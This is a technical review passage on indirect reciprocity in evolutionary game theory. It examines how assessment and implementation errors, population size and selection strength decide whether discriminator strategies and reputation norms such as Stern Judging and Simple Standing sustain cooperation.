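A finite population with this norm has only one stationary distribution, because any verdict can be wrong. If it starts all-bad, it will eventually recover, but only once enough lenient mistakes happen close together to push it past the tipping point before harsh mistakes undo them.

The table gives the average wait, calculated from the model with α = 0.0001, β = 0.05 and no implementation errors. Observers assess one randomly chosen player at a time, in a group with two random others. The last column assumes that they assess each player once a day.

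| Population size | Assessments per player before recovery | Time at one assessment a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28,000 | 76 years |
| 100 | 65,000 | 180 years |
| 200 | 700,000 | 1,900 years |
| 1,000 | about 6 × 10^14 | over a trillion years |

In a larger population, the tipping point is a larger number of people, so reaching it by chance is less likely. *Large Fluctuations in Anti-Coordination Games on Scale-Free Graphs* (2017) describes the same exponential growth with population size N in games where players do best by choosing different actions and any player can meet any other.

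Physicists call a state like this, which lasts a long time but not forever, metastable. *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (2016) describes how the population first settles quickly into a distribution around the nearby stable point, and how probability then leaks out of that distribution very slowly. In the copying populations, by contrast, the influence of the starting reputations fades at a rate that doesn't depend on population size.

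Escape in the other direction, from mostly good to all-bad, is far rarer here. It takes more than 10^24 assessments on average, even with 50 players. The stationary distribution therefore puts almost all its weight on the good state. This is correct but has no practical use for a population of 1,000 that starts all-bad, because recovery would take too long for anyone to observe.

Chemists call this mismatch Keizer's paradox. The equation for g assumes an infinite population and follows it over time, so where g settles depends on where it starts. The stationary distribution describes a finite population after unlimited time, when the starting point no longer matters. *Bistability* (2015) attributes the mismatch to the order in which the two limits are taken. *One-Dimensional Birth-Death Process and Delbrück-Gillespie Theory of Mesoscopic Nonlinear Chemical Reactions* (2012) adds that a time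 that is effectively infinite for the equation is still very short for the random process.

The starting point can also affect how long a process takes to get close to its stationary distribution. *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (2012) measures this time. For 100 players in a game that rewards matching the majority, the stationary distribution had two peaks and the time was very sensitive to the initial state.

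An observer with limited time needs to know which side of the tipping point the population started on and how long an escape takes. If an escape takes much longer than the observation period, the appropriate distribution is the one around the nearby stable point.

None of the three studies with several equilibria chose between them by how much time a population spends at each in the long run. Wei and colleagues took the stable state with the most good players, because they were looking for norms that can sustain cooperation. That choice probably made no difference to their main search, which set every error rate to 0.02 and so had no excess of harsh mistakes. In the example above, the same choice also agrees with the stationary distribution. But if half of all attempts to contribute fail, the upper equilibrium drops to 0.35, and a large population would spend nearly all its time at the lower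 one.

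## How errors change which strategies survive

In the populations described so far, nobody changes strategy. Evolutionary game theorists usually let players compare payoffs from time to time and copy those who earn more, so strategies with above-average payoffs spread. They call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, the few players who do something else earn less. The discriminator strategy can be evolutionarily stable only when there are errors, and then only under some assessment rules.

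### The tie between AllC and Disc

Suppose everyone plays Disc, everyone is good and nobody makes mistakes. If a few players switch to AllC, nothing changes, because discriminators who meet only good recipients also help everyone. The two strategies earn the same, so chance alone can make AllC more common.

Losing discriminators is dangerous because only they refuse to help defectors. Let a round consist of one turn as donor and one as recipient, and let z be the share of discriminators, with AllC making up the rest. Everyone earns b − c per round. A rare defector never helps and soon gets a bad reputation, after which only AllC players help it, so it earns b(1 − z). This exceeds b − c when z is below c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, defectors can spread once discriminators fall below 20% of the population.

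Direct reciprocity, in which the same two players meet repeatedly, has the same weakness. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, recall that John Maynard Smith called Tit for Tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, evolutionarily stable. Selten and Hammerstein objected in 1984 that unconditional cooperators do just as well against it.

Brandt and Sigmund also describe an odd consequence of the tie, which occurs in error-free models where every player has the same number of rounds. If defectors arrive when discriminators are only moderately rare, the defectors first multiply by exploiting AllC players, then die out once they are mostly among discriminators. The failed invasion leaves more discriminators than before, so cooperators are safer if defectors try to invade often. During long periods without invasions, the discriminators can disappear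 by chance.

### How errors break the tie

Errors give some recipients bad reputations. AllC players still help these recipients, but discriminators refuse. A discriminator saves the cost c with each refusal but may lose its own good reputation. Which strategy does better depends on how observers judge the refusal.

If a player is good for a share u of the time and tries to help a share s of recipients, the player's payoff per round among discriminators is

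(1 − e1)(b·u − c·s).

The next table applies this to a population of discriminators with b = 5, c = 1, e1 = 0.08 and e2 = 0.01, using the shares of time that rare players spend in good standing.

| Assessment rule | Disc (everyone else) | A rare AllC player | A rare AllD player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 0.37 | 3.27 | 0.05 |
| Shunning | 0.37 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Simple Standing | 3.38 | 3.30 | 0.42 |
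| Stern Judging | 3.38 | 2.96 | 0.42 |

Errors favour Disc over AllC under three of the four rules. Under Simple Standing, both strategies have equally good reputations, so Disc players gain only the cost they save by not helping bad recipients. Under Stern Judging, AllC players also lose their good reputations by helping bad recipients, which makes the payoff gap 5.5 times as large.

Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the advantage of Disc is proportional to the share of bad players, which is roughly e1 + e2. Rare errors therefore break the tie in Disc's favor, but only weakly. If both errors become a hundred times rarer, the advantage also shrinks to about a hundredth of its size.

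Under Shunning, discriminators beat both rivals although they help in only 9% of encounters. A strategy can be stable without producing much cooperation.

Scoring is the exception. Under this norm, a rare AllC player earns almost nine times as much as the discriminators, because their refusals keep ruining one another's reputations.

### The case against Scoring

In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd concluded that Scoring can't sustain indirect reciprocity once errors occur, while a standing rule can. In *Three-person game facilitates indirect reciprocity under image scoring*, Suzuki and Akiyama retell the argument. AllC invades a population of discriminators because its players stay good while discriminators retaliate against each other's mistakes. The two strategies then settle into a mixture, but random changes eventually reduce the share of discriminators, and defectors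 take over.

The reason defectors can enter this mixture is that payoffs under Scoring are linear in the amount of help a player gives. If a player's help succeeds in a share h of donor turns, the player is good for a share e2 + (1 − 2e2)h of the time. Apart from the help that AllC players give to everyone, the player's payoff per round is

(1 − e1)·b·z·[e2 + (1 − 2e2)h] − c·h.

Giving more help therefore pays at any h if z is above

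c / [(1 − e1)(1 − 2e2)b],

and never pays if z is below it. With the numbers in the table, this threshold is 22%. Above it AllC does best, and below it AllD does best. Discriminators help less than AllC players and more than defectors, so they always come in the middle. At the threshold all three strategies earn the same.

AllC therefore spreads among discriminators until they make up 22% of the population. While this mixture lasts, 89% of players have good reputations and donors help in about 90% of encounters, but nothing in it selects against defectors.

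Under a standing rule, discriminators keep their good reputations when they refuse to help bad recipients. They can then help less than AllC players without having worse reputations, which removes the link between help and reputation that produces the three-way tie. The drawback is that observers must also know the recipient's reputation.

### Replies in defence of Scoring

Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, found the three-way tie to be very robust. In their model, players enter the population one at a time, and donors know the recipient's score only with some probability. Whenever AllC and Disc do equally well, AllD does too, whatever the distribution of lifetimes. This holds even if the strategies have different error rates or discriminators distrust strangers instead of trusting them.

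In their longer paper, Brandt and Sigmund show that the tie is a line of resting points, all with the same share of discriminators but with different proportions of AllC and AllD. At the error rates in the table, selection corrects small changes in the share of discriminators as long as AllC players make up at least 8% of the population and defectors at most 70%. But nothing stops the population from drifting along the line. Once defectors exceed 70%, a small loss of discriminators lets the defectors take over completely.

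For direct reciprocity with errors, Brandt and Sigmund found closed cycles instead, in which unconditional cooperators, defectors and Tit for Tat players rise and fall in turn. The average share of defectors over a cycle can be very small if errors are rare. In both models, random shocks still eventually lead to defectors taking over.

Several changes to the model make Scoring work. Fishman showed in 2003 that a mixture of AllC and Disc can repel defectors if everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds, whereas Panchanathan and Boyd had assumed a constant chance of another round. Brandt and Sigmund consider both assumptions unrealistic and instead propose that players get to know more people as they age. An older discriminator recognises more bad recipients and saves more by refusing them, but suffers only for earlier refusals, made when the player recognised fewer. This gives discriminators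 a small extra advantage over AllC.

For example, suppose players know 80% of their recipients' scores on average, and knew 75% one round earlier. With e1 = 0.08, b = 5 and c = 1, AllC and Disc do equally well when 29% of players are discriminators, while defectors do better only when that share is below 27%. The mixture of AllC and Disc is then stable if most players live for more than one round. A population that starts with too many defectors still ends up with only defectors.

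Suzuki and Akiyama instead put players in groups of three, where discriminators cooperate only if both of the others are good. An AllC player who joins two discriminators gains little from a good reputation, because each discriminator may still refuse to cooperate if the other discriminator is bad. With an implementation error of 0.01 and an average of 20 rounds per generation, discriminators resist both AllC and AllD if c/b is between about 0.05 and 0.8.

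In a population of only discriminators, implementation errors gradually give everyone a bad reputation, so cooperation disappears. High cooperation requires a mixture in which AllC players maintain good reputations and discriminators keep defectors out. Suzuki and Akiyama found that such a mixture can recover from shocks if c/b is below about 0.4.

Ulrich Berger's *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity* (2011) proposes "tolerant scoring", which still uses only the recipient's acts but forgives a single refusal. Suppose donors look at two of the recipient's past acts, picked at random, and refuse only if both were refusals. If observers make no mistakes, the share p of encounters in which discriminators help satisfies

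p = (1 − e1)[1 − (1 − p)²],

which gives p = (1 − 2e1)/(1 − e1), or 91% at e1 = 0.08. Under ordinary Scoring with the same errors, helping dies out.

Tolerance also makes payoff a curved function of how often a player helps. Someone who already helps most of the time gains little from helping more, since two recorded refusals are already unlikely. AllC, AllD and Disc therefore can't all earn the same payoff. Tolerant discriminators beat AllC if b[1 − (1 − e1)²] is less than c, and the left side is 0.77 when b = 5, c = 1 and e1 = 0.08. They also beat defectors easily, but a player who skipped about one in forty of their attempts to help would earn about 0.002 more per round than they do. So the claim that Scoring cannot work is right for two-player games in which donors consider one past act, have the same amount of information at every age and always have the same chance of playing another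 round, but it doesn't extend to all rules that ignore the recipient's reputation.

### What a good reputation is worth

Comparing payoffs against AllC and AllD leaves out the other action rules. Glynatsi and colleagues cover all of them by calculating v, how much more a player will earn in the future if their reputation is good now instead of bad.

Take discriminators under a second-order rule, and leave implementation errors aside. In the next encounter, a player is equally likely to be recipient or donor. A recipient with a good reputation gains b and keeps the reputation. A donor gets a new reputation that doesn't depend on the old one, so the advantage ends. Therefore

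v = ½(b + v) + ½ × 0,

and v = b. A good reputation is worth exactly one act of help.

For third-order rules, the donor's old reputation can affect both the donor's action and the verdict. The general result is

v = (extra help received − extra cost paid) / (1 − S).

The numerator compares a good player with a bad one, per turn as recipient and per turn as donor. S is how much more likely a good donor is than a bad donor to have a good reputation after its turn. If S is large, a good reputation lasts longer and is worth more. Implementation errors multiply b and c by 1 − e1, because failed help has no cost or benefit.

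The formula relies on a stationary state that doesn't depend on the starting reputations. The extra help, the extra cost and S are averages over encounters with good and bad players, weighted by the long-run share g*. If g* varied with the starting reputations, the same norm could have several values of v, and whether it is stable might depend on where the population started.

The effect of a player's own starting reputation must also fade. A player's total future payoff grows without limit whether they start good or bad, and only the difference between the two totals converges. Suppose everyone is bad under L7 and observers make no mistakes. A single good player would refuse everyone, stay good and receive help forever, while a bad player would stay bad. S is then 1, so the formula divides by zero. Any assessment error prevents this, so Glynatsi and colleagues don't need the usual assumption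 that players value future payoffs less than present ones.

### Stability at positive error rates

Once v is known, the decision to help is a simple comparison. Helping pays if

(chance of a good reputation after helping − chance after refusing) × v > c.

An action rule is evolutionarily stable if this inequality holds wherever the rule prescribes helping and the reverse inequality holds wherever it prescribes refusing. The four cases to check are the combinations of donor and recipient reputation. Murase and Hilbe earlier gave such conditions for cooperative norms as error rates approach zero. Glynatsi and colleagues proved them for any error rates and any level of cooperation.

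AllD, the strategy of never helping, is stable under every assessment rule because a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody responds to it.

For discriminators under Scoring, the conditions contradict each other. Helping improves a donor's reputation by the same amount whether the recipient is good or bad, so the same gain would have to be above c for good recipients and below c for bad ones. This contradiction also rules out every other first-order rule that judges one act at a time. Shunning meets the conditions because helping a bad recipient brings no gain in reputation. The conditions restrict only the difference between two verdicts, so stable norms can have almost any level of cooperation, as Glynatsi and colleagues point out.

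When errors are very rare, the leading eight need only b > c to survive, while the secondary sixteen need b > 2c. Under the secondary sixteen, a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and still becomes good. Only a good donor gives up c to help that recipient, so a good reputation is worth b − c instead of b, and this must still exceed c.

At larger error rates, the leading eight no longer have the same threshold. The next table uses the formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues with e1 = 0.08 and e2 = 0.01, and its middle column assumes b = 5 and c = 1.

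| Norm | Value of a good reputation | Stable if b/c is above |
|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 | 4.32 | 1.111 |
| L3 to L6 | 4.60 | 1.109 |
| L7, L8 | 5.04 | 1.012 |

L7 and L8 do best because a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad, so the difference between good and bad reputations lasts longer. If observers make no mistakes, both are stable for any b above c, however often donors fail to help. Failures create more bad recipients, and because meeting one leaves a donor's reputation unchanged, good reputations last longer, which exactly offsets the failed attempts to help.

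If observers sometimes mistake refusals for help, L7 and L8 differ. In numerical examples with b = 1 and c = 0.8, Glynatsi and colleagues found that L7 is stable over the widest range of error rates.

Stern Judging (L6) and Simple Standing (L3) have identical thresholds, which is surprising because Stern Judging often does better in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it does better because players who deviate from it lose more. They tested all 15 alternative action rules against each norm, and deviators lost more payoff on average under Stern Judging. The payoffs of AllC among discriminators fit this explanation, since an AllC player earns 0.42 less than the residents under Stern Judging but only 0.08 less under Simple Standing.

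### How many wrong verdicts cooperation can survive

If assessment errors are the only errors, discriminators under Simple Standing or Stern Judging are stable if

(1 − 2e2)b > c.

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* gives this condition as the limit for norms in which donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones. If b = 2, c = 1 and e2 = 0.1, a donor who meets a good recipient gets a good reputation with probability 0.9 after helping and 0.1 after refusing. Helping therefore adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in expected future help, which exceeds the cost of 1. With e2 = 0.3, it adds only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so refusing is the better strategy. The limit is e2 = 0.25 when b = 2 and rises to 0.4 when b = 5.

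The factor 1 − 2e2 comes from Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), who called it "social resolution" in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*. It is the share of verdicts that carry information. An error rate of 0.1 is equivalent to applying the rule correctly in 80% of cases and tossing a coin in the other 20%, because half the tosses give the right answer.

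Other errors tighten the condition by further factors. If donors fail to help with probability e1 and observers mistake a refusal for help with probability m, Simple Standing and Stern Judging need

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2e2)(1 − e1)(1 − m)].

Whether missing information makes cooperation harder to sustain depends on what is missing. If observers see only half of all acts, each act is half as likely to change the donor's reputation, but the resulting reputation lasts twice as long. These effects cancel, so the condition for cooperation stays the same. If donors and observers can identify a recipient's reputation only half the time, cooperation requires b > 2c, because a good reputation then makes a difference in only half the encounters. Stable cooperation in that model also requires donors to help recipients whose reputation is unknown. Panchanathan and Boyd had likewise concluded that selection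 should favour trust between strangers.

Punishing bad players can keep a norm stable when verdicts are less reliable. Suppose donors can give up 0.5 to reduce a bad recipient's payoff by 4, with b = 2 and c = 1 as before. The larger gap between good and bad players' payoffs then keeps the norm stable up to e2 = 0.42 instead of 0.25. But many of the punished players are bad only by mistake, and above e2 = 0.18 everyone earns less than in a population of defectors. This includes the whole range from 0.25 to 0.42, where cooperation is stable only because of punishment. Punishment works better when the errors are overlooked refusals, because these don't give honest players bad reputations.

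### Rules that are random by design

Some assessment rules assign a good reputation with a probability between 0 and 1. For instance, an observer might deliberately forgive one refusal in five. To a donor, this can look the same as an observer's mistake. Any rule applied with assessment errors has the same effect as some probabilistic rule applied without errors.

An assessment error affects every verdict at the same rate, so no verdict can be more certain than 1 − e2. A rule that is random by design can be lenient in one situation and completely strict in another, so it may remove only one of the reputation chain's two absorbing states. For example, if observers make no errors, always approve of help, and approve of 80% of refusals, discriminators leave the all-bad state quickly but never leave the all-good state.

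Deliberate leniency can also make discriminators stable. Rules between Scoring and Simple Standing approve of refusing a bad recipient with probability q. With b = 5, c = 1, e1 = 0.08 and e2 = 0.01, discriminators are stable against AllC once q exceeds 0.78, so observers must excuse most justified refusals, but not all.

Generous Scoring applies the same leniency to every refusal, whoever the recipient is. Observers approve of help and approve of a refusal with probability

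1 − c / [(1 − 2e2)b].

With b = 5, c = 1, e1 = 0 and e2 = 0.01, helping and refusing have equal payoffs if a refusal is judged good with probability 0.796 before assessment errors. After those errors, a donor becomes good with probability 0.99 by helping and 0.79 by refusing. The difference of 0.2 is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 in future help, which equals the cost of helping. About 99% of discriminators are good. Discriminators, a rare AllC player and a rare defector all earn 3.95 per round.

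Glynatsi and colleagues call such norms equalizers because every rare strategy earns the same payoff as the residents. This extends the tie between AllC and Disc to every possible action rule, and it is just as fragile. If AllC or AllD players replace some discriminators by chance, fewer donors respond to reputations. A good reputation is then worth less than b, so helping no longer recovers its cost and defectors gain an advantage.

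Glynatsi and colleagues note that no action rule with random choices can be evolutionarily stable. In any given situation, either helping or refusing has the higher payoff, or their payoffs are equal and selection doesn't prevent drift. Observers' judgments, by contrast, can be random because, with public reputations, a single player can't change how the population judges people.

### Near-ties among the leading eight

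Errors also separate strategies that differ only in whether a bad donor helps a bad recipient. The 2026 study *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* pairs each of the leading eight with a "counterpart" that uses the same assessment rule but reverses this action. Under L3, for example, a bad donor refuses to help a bad recipient, while under its counterpart the donor helps. Without errors, the two almost always behave the same way.

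With errors, the counterpart loses to the original by a very small margin. At e1 = e2 = 0.02, about 4% of players under L3 are bad, so bad donors meet bad recipients in about 0.15% of encounters. A player who follows L3 saves the cost of helping only in those encounters. This advantage is proportional to the square of the error rates, whereas Disc's advantage over AllC is proportional to the error rates.

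Such a small advantage is easy to reverse. In the study, rare newcomers sometimes ignore the recipient's own reputation and rely on the "standing" of the resident strategy, meaning its long-run share of good players. They then refuse some good recipients and help some bad ones. If newcomers do this with probability ν, a player who follows L3 can no longer invade the counterpart once ν exceeds roughly

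(e1 + e2)c/b,

plus smaller terms. With both error rates at 0.02, b = 1.5 and c = 1, the threshold is about 3%.

At these values, an exhaustive search found 25 stable combinations of norm and strategy that produce some cooperation when newcomers never stereotype, 44 when they stereotype 20% of the time, and 60 when they always do. The added combinations include the eight counterparts, which are nearly as cooperative as the leading eight.

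This extra stability arises because only the newcomers in the model stereotype, while the residents keep using individual reputations. Newcomers therefore make mistakes that residents don't. Stereotyping gives no additional protection against AllD, because AllD players ignore reputations, and the added strategies could already resist defectors without it.

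## Population size and weak selection

The stability conditions so far assume an infinite population, in which the strategy with the higher payoff always spreads. In a village of 50 people, chance also matters. Someone may copy a neighbour who is doing worse, and a strategy with a lower payoff can end up as the only one left. To predict how much people help in the long run, we therefore need to know how often each strategy replaces each of the others.

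### A fast chain and a slow chain

Santos and colleagues use two Markov chains. The fast one, the reputation chain, describes how reputations change while all players keep their strategies. The slow one describes how the number of players using each strategy changes. Before each step of the slow chain, the fast chain runs until it reaches its stationary distribution, which determines the average payoff of each strategy.

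One player then compares her strategy's payoff with that of another randomly chosen player. If the other strategy earns Δf more, she copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔf)).

This is the Fermi rule, and β is the selection strength. Suppose an AllC player meets a discriminator who earns 0.42 more, the payoff gap for a rare AllC player under Stern Judging. She copies him with probability 0.985 if β = 10, 0.60 if β = 1 and 0.501 if β = 0.01. If β = 0, the probability is 0.5 whatever the payoffs. Selection is weak when β is so small that players copy worse strategies almost as often as better ones.

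### The chance of taking over

If one player adopts a new strategy and no other new strategy appears, eventually either everyone uses it or nobody does. The probability that everyone ends up using it is the strategy's fixation probability, ρ.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive ρ as follows. Let φ_j be the chance that a strategy with j players takes over. The next change takes j up or down by one, so φ_j is a weighted average of φ_(j+1) and φ_(j−1). This means that each increase, from φ_j to φ_(j+1), equals the previous increase times γ_j, the chance of a fall in j divided by the chance of a rise. All the increases add up to 1, because φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. Therefore

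ρ = φ_1 = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2…γ_(N−1)).

Under the Fermi rule, γ_j = e^(−βΔf(j)), where Δf(j) is the new strategy's payoff advantage when j players use it. If the advantage is always zero, or if β = 0, every γ_j is 1 and ρ equals the neutral value, 1/N.

For example, a single defector among AllC players saves the cost of helping. He also has one more potential helper than each AllC player, because no player can be her own helper. With b = 5, c = 1 and e1 = 0.08, his payoff advantage is 0.92 × [1 + 5/(N − 1)], or 1.01 for N = 50. At β = 1 he takes over with probability 0.64, 32 times the neutral value.

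### The cooperation index

Santos and colleagues assume that new strategies appear so rarely that each one has taken over or died out before the next arrives. The population then nearly always has a single strategy, so its changes can be modeled as a Markov chain with only four states: AllC, AllD, Disc and pDisc. A new strategy is equally likely to be any of the three not already present, so the chain moves from one state to another with probability ρ/3, where ρ is the probability that the new strategy takes over. The chain's stationary distribution gives the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

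The cooperation index η is the average rate of helping in these four populations, weighted by those shares of time.

Fifty players can be divided among four strategies in 23,426 ways, but this approximation needs only the 294 that mix exactly two strategies. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) gives 1/(N ln N) as the mutation rate below which the approximation is safe to use, or about 0.005 for N = 50 players.

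### When payoffs make no difference

At β = 0 every fixation probability is 1/N, so the population spends a quarter of its time with each strategy. Cooperation then depends only on the reputations in the four populations. AllC players help in a share 1 − e1 of encounters, discriminators in (1 − e1)g* and pDisc players in (1 − e1)(1 − g*), so the index is

η = (1 − e1)/4 × (2 + g*_Disc − g*_pDisc).

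The table applies this formula with e1 = 0.08, e2 = 0.01 and no misperceived reputations. Its values are calculations from the model, not figures from the 2016 study.

| Assessment rule | Disc players help | pDisc players help | η at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 84% | 84% | 0.65 |
| Simple Standing | 84% | 46% | 0.56 |
| Shunning | 9% | 91% | 0.48 |
| Scoring | 9% | 48% | 0.37 |

The values hold for any population size, because the average rate of helping depends only on the average number of good players. If donors and observers also misperceive reputations with probability 0.01, as in the study, the index becomes 0.64, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.39 for the four rules. So the rules differ considerably even when players ignore payoffs.

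Without errors, the index would depend on the starting reputations under Shunning and Scoring. If everyone starts good, the index is 0.75 under both Stern Judging and Shunning, and 0.625 under both Simple Standing and Scoring. If everyone starts bad, it falls to 0.5 under Shunning and 0.375 under Scoring but stays the same under the other two. When errors are very rare and implementation errors are eight times as common as assessment errors, the index is 0.525 under Shunning and 0.40 under Scoring, whatever the starting reputations.

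### A little selection

When β is small, we can replace e^(−βΔf) by 1 − βΔf in the formula for ρ. This gives

ρ ≈ 1/N + (β/N²) × Σ (N − j)Δf(j),

with the sum running from j = 1 to N − 1. The payoff advantage at j = 1 counts most, because γ_1 appears in every product in the exact formula, while γ_(N−1) appears only in the last.

In *Universality of weak selection* (2010), Wu, Altrock and colleagues derive the version for payoff differences that are linear in j, and require βN to be much less than 1. They also show that other imitation rules give the same result once β is rescaled, provided players sometimes copy someone with an equal payoff and respond to very small payoff differences.

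The formula needs a single value of Δf for each j, but without errors there may be more than one. For example, with 49 AllC players and one discriminator under Shunning, the error-free record ends up either all good or all bad. If it is all good, both strategies help everyone and Δf = 0. If it is all bad, the discriminator refuses everyone and still receives help, so she earns 1.10 more. At β = 1, her strategy takes over with probability 0.02 if the record is always all good and 0.67 if it is always all bad. Assessment errors give the reputation chain a unique stationary distribution, so each mixture of strategies has one average payoff difference.

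*Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) relies on the same property when players hold private opinions. Murase and Hilbe used about 550 million simulations to estimate payoffs for mixtures of 2,080 strategies, and the initial opinions didn't affect the long-run averages.

### Why the one-third rule can fail

If Δf is linear in j, the weighted sum has the same sign as Δf at j = (N + 1)/3. This gives a well-known rule of thumb for games in which each strategy does better than the other once it is common enough: in a large population under weak selection, a lone newcomer has a better than neutral chance of taking over if its tipping point is below one third of the population.

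Reputations can make Δf curved. In a large population with a share x of discriminators and the rest defectors, the discriminators' advantage is

Δf = (1 − e1) × g × [b(ε − e2)x − c],

where g is the share of good players in the mixture. The bracket is linear in x, but g also rises with x. Discriminators therefore lose relatively little when they are rare, and gain more when they are common.

The tipping point is c/[b(ε − e2)] under all four assessment rules. At the usual error rates, weighting the curved advantage gives a lone discriminator a better than neutral chance of taking over if the tipping point is below 0.366 under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, or below 0.440 under Scoring and Shunning. For b = 3 and c = 1, the tipping point is 0.370. Because this is above one third, the one-third rule predicts a worse than neutral chance under all four rules, which is wrong for Scoring and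 Shunning.

*Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (2010) reports that the rule also fails in games with more than two players, where the condition for a better-than-neutral chance no longer depends directly on the tipping point.

Few weak-selection analyses of indirect reciprocity seem to follow changing reputations as well. In *Transforming the Dilemma*, Taylor and Nowak (2007) describe a simpler game to which the one-third rule does apply. Cooperators help everyone except players they know to be defectors, and they know a given player's reputation with probability q. For b = 5 and c = 1, under this rule, selection favours a lone cooperator if q is above 3/7. But reputations in this game are always correct, so it can't show what assessment errors do. Wei and colleagues include errors in their group model, but they study rare newcomers in an infinite population.

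### Which way selection pushes cooperation

The approximation for ρ also shows how the cooperation index changes as β rises from zero. To first order, strategy i occupies a share of time

1/4 + (β/16) × (sum of its payoff advantages over the three rivals, across all mixtures).

Multiplying the change in each share by the corresponding rate of helping gives the slopes below. They are again calculated from the model for large N, with b = 5, c = 1, e1 = 0.08, e2 = 0.01 and no misperception.

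| Assessment rule | η at β = 0 | Initial change in η per unit of βN |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 0.65 | +0.04 |
| Simple Standing | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Shunning | 0.48 | −0.19 |
| Scoring | 0.37 | −0.14 |

Weak selection increases cooperation only under Stern Judging. Under that norm, it favours Disc and pDisc, which both help in 84% of encounters, over AllC and AllD. Cooperation falls most steeply under Shunning because the two strategies that help most, AllC and pDisc, both become less common.

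These slopes are reliable only when βN is well below 1. With 50 players and β = 0.001, βN is 0.05 and the index changes by at most 0.01. Santos and colleagues use β = 1 for their main results, so βN is 50 for a population of the same size.

The strategy that weak selection favours can do badly under stronger selection. Under Simple Standing, pDisc gains most when selection is weak, mainly because it does so well against AllC. At β = 1 and N = 50, however, a single defector takes over a population of pDisc players more than a third of the time, and pDisc almost never takes over from defectors. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, point to earlier examples of such changes in rank in multiplayer games with three or more strategies.

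### Results at β = 1

Santos and colleagues found that Stern Judging produces the most cooperation at every population size they examined, with b = 5, c = 1, e1 = 0.08, and assessment errors and misperception both at 0.01. Simple Standing produces less in small populations but approaches Stern Judging as N grows. Shunning does worse because it gives too many players a bad reputation. Scoring generally does worst of the four, except in very small populations.

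At N = 50, a population under Stern Judging spends about half its time with only discriminators and the other half with only pDisc players. Players help in 82% of encounters in either case at these error rates, so the index must be close to 0.82. Selection has raised it well above its value of 0.64 at β = 0.

Under Simple Standing, Shunning and Stern Judging, no other strategy has a better-than-neutral chance of replacing Disc in populations of 5 to 130, so Disc is what Santos and colleagues call "evolutionary robust". Even so, a small population under Simple Standing can lose its discriminators by chance. Under Scoring, no strategy is robust, and AllD dominates.

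Population size matters so much under Simple Standing because Disc has only a small advantage over AllC, about 0.075 per round in a large population without misperception. If we treat this gap as constant, the fixation formula gives the chance that a single AllC player replaces the discriminators:

| Population size | Neutral chance | Chance under Simple Standing, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 17% |
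| 50 | 2% | 0.18% |
| 130 | 0.8% | 0.0004% |

Defectors easily replace AllC once it has taken over. Selection barely protects discriminators from this sequence in a population of five, but almost always does in a population of 130. Under Stern Judging, the gap is more than five times as large, and the chance is already below one in a billion at N = 50.

Discriminators must also be able to return after AllD takes over. A lone discriminator has the same payoffs against defectors under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, and its strategy must spread past the same tipping point, 22% of the population. For large N, the chance that discriminators replace AllD shrinks roughly as e^(−0.053N), while the chance that AllC replaces discriminators under Simple Standing shrinks faster, as e^(−0.075N). Large populations therefore spend most of their time with discriminators.

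### How each error changes the ranking

Santos and colleagues then varied one error at a time in a population of 60.

| More frequent error | Simple Standing | Shunning |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment error | more cooperation | more cooperation |
| Implementation error | more cooperation | less cooperation |
| Misperceived reputation | less cooperation | less cooperation |

Stern Judging stayed ahead throughout, although misperception reduced cooperation under all the rules. The effects of errors were generally stronger in larger populations.

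Simple Standing benefits from the first two errors because they create recipients with bad reputations, who give Disc its advantage over AllC. Under Shunning, assessment errors give some players good reputations they would otherwise lack, while implementation errors create more bad reputations. With assessment errors and misperception at 0.01, a population of discriminators under Shunning helps in 26% of encounters if e1 = 0, but in only 9% if e1 = 0.08.

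Shunning can overtake Simple Standing when implementation errors are rare, the population is fairly large, and β is high. The model's payoffs suggest two reasons.

Under Simple Standing, discriminators lose their protection against AllC because misperceiving good recipients as bad damages their reputations but not those of AllC players. With misperception and assessment errors at 0.01, a rare AllC player earns more than the discriminators around her if e1 is below about 2%. AllC can then replace the discriminators, which allows defectors to invade.

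Second, discriminators find it much harder to return under Simple Standing. About half of defectors have good reputations under this rule, so at e1 = 0 a lone discriminator among them loses 0.50 per round by helping people who never help back. Under Shunning, nearly all defectors have bad reputations, and the same discriminator loses only 0.02. A larger population or stronger selection makes discriminators much less likely to return under Simple Standing but has little effect under Shunning.

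Even where Shunning leads, it probably doesn't produce much cooperation. Santos and colleagues also report that in large populations with few implementation or assessment errors, Stern Judging is the only norm that promotes cooperation.

### Slow change is not weak selection

All these payoff calculations assume that reputations settle before strategies change. Weak selection doesn't justify this assumption, because β determines how strongly payoffs influence copying, while the assumption concerns how many encounters take place between strategy changes.

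If players reconsider their strategies only once every thousand encounters, reputations have time to settle even under the strongest possible selection, where players copy only strategies with higher payoffs. With no selection (β = 0), players who reconsider after every encounter keep switching strategies at random, so many reputations reflect strategies that their owners have already abandoned. The averages used to calculate Δf would then be wrong.

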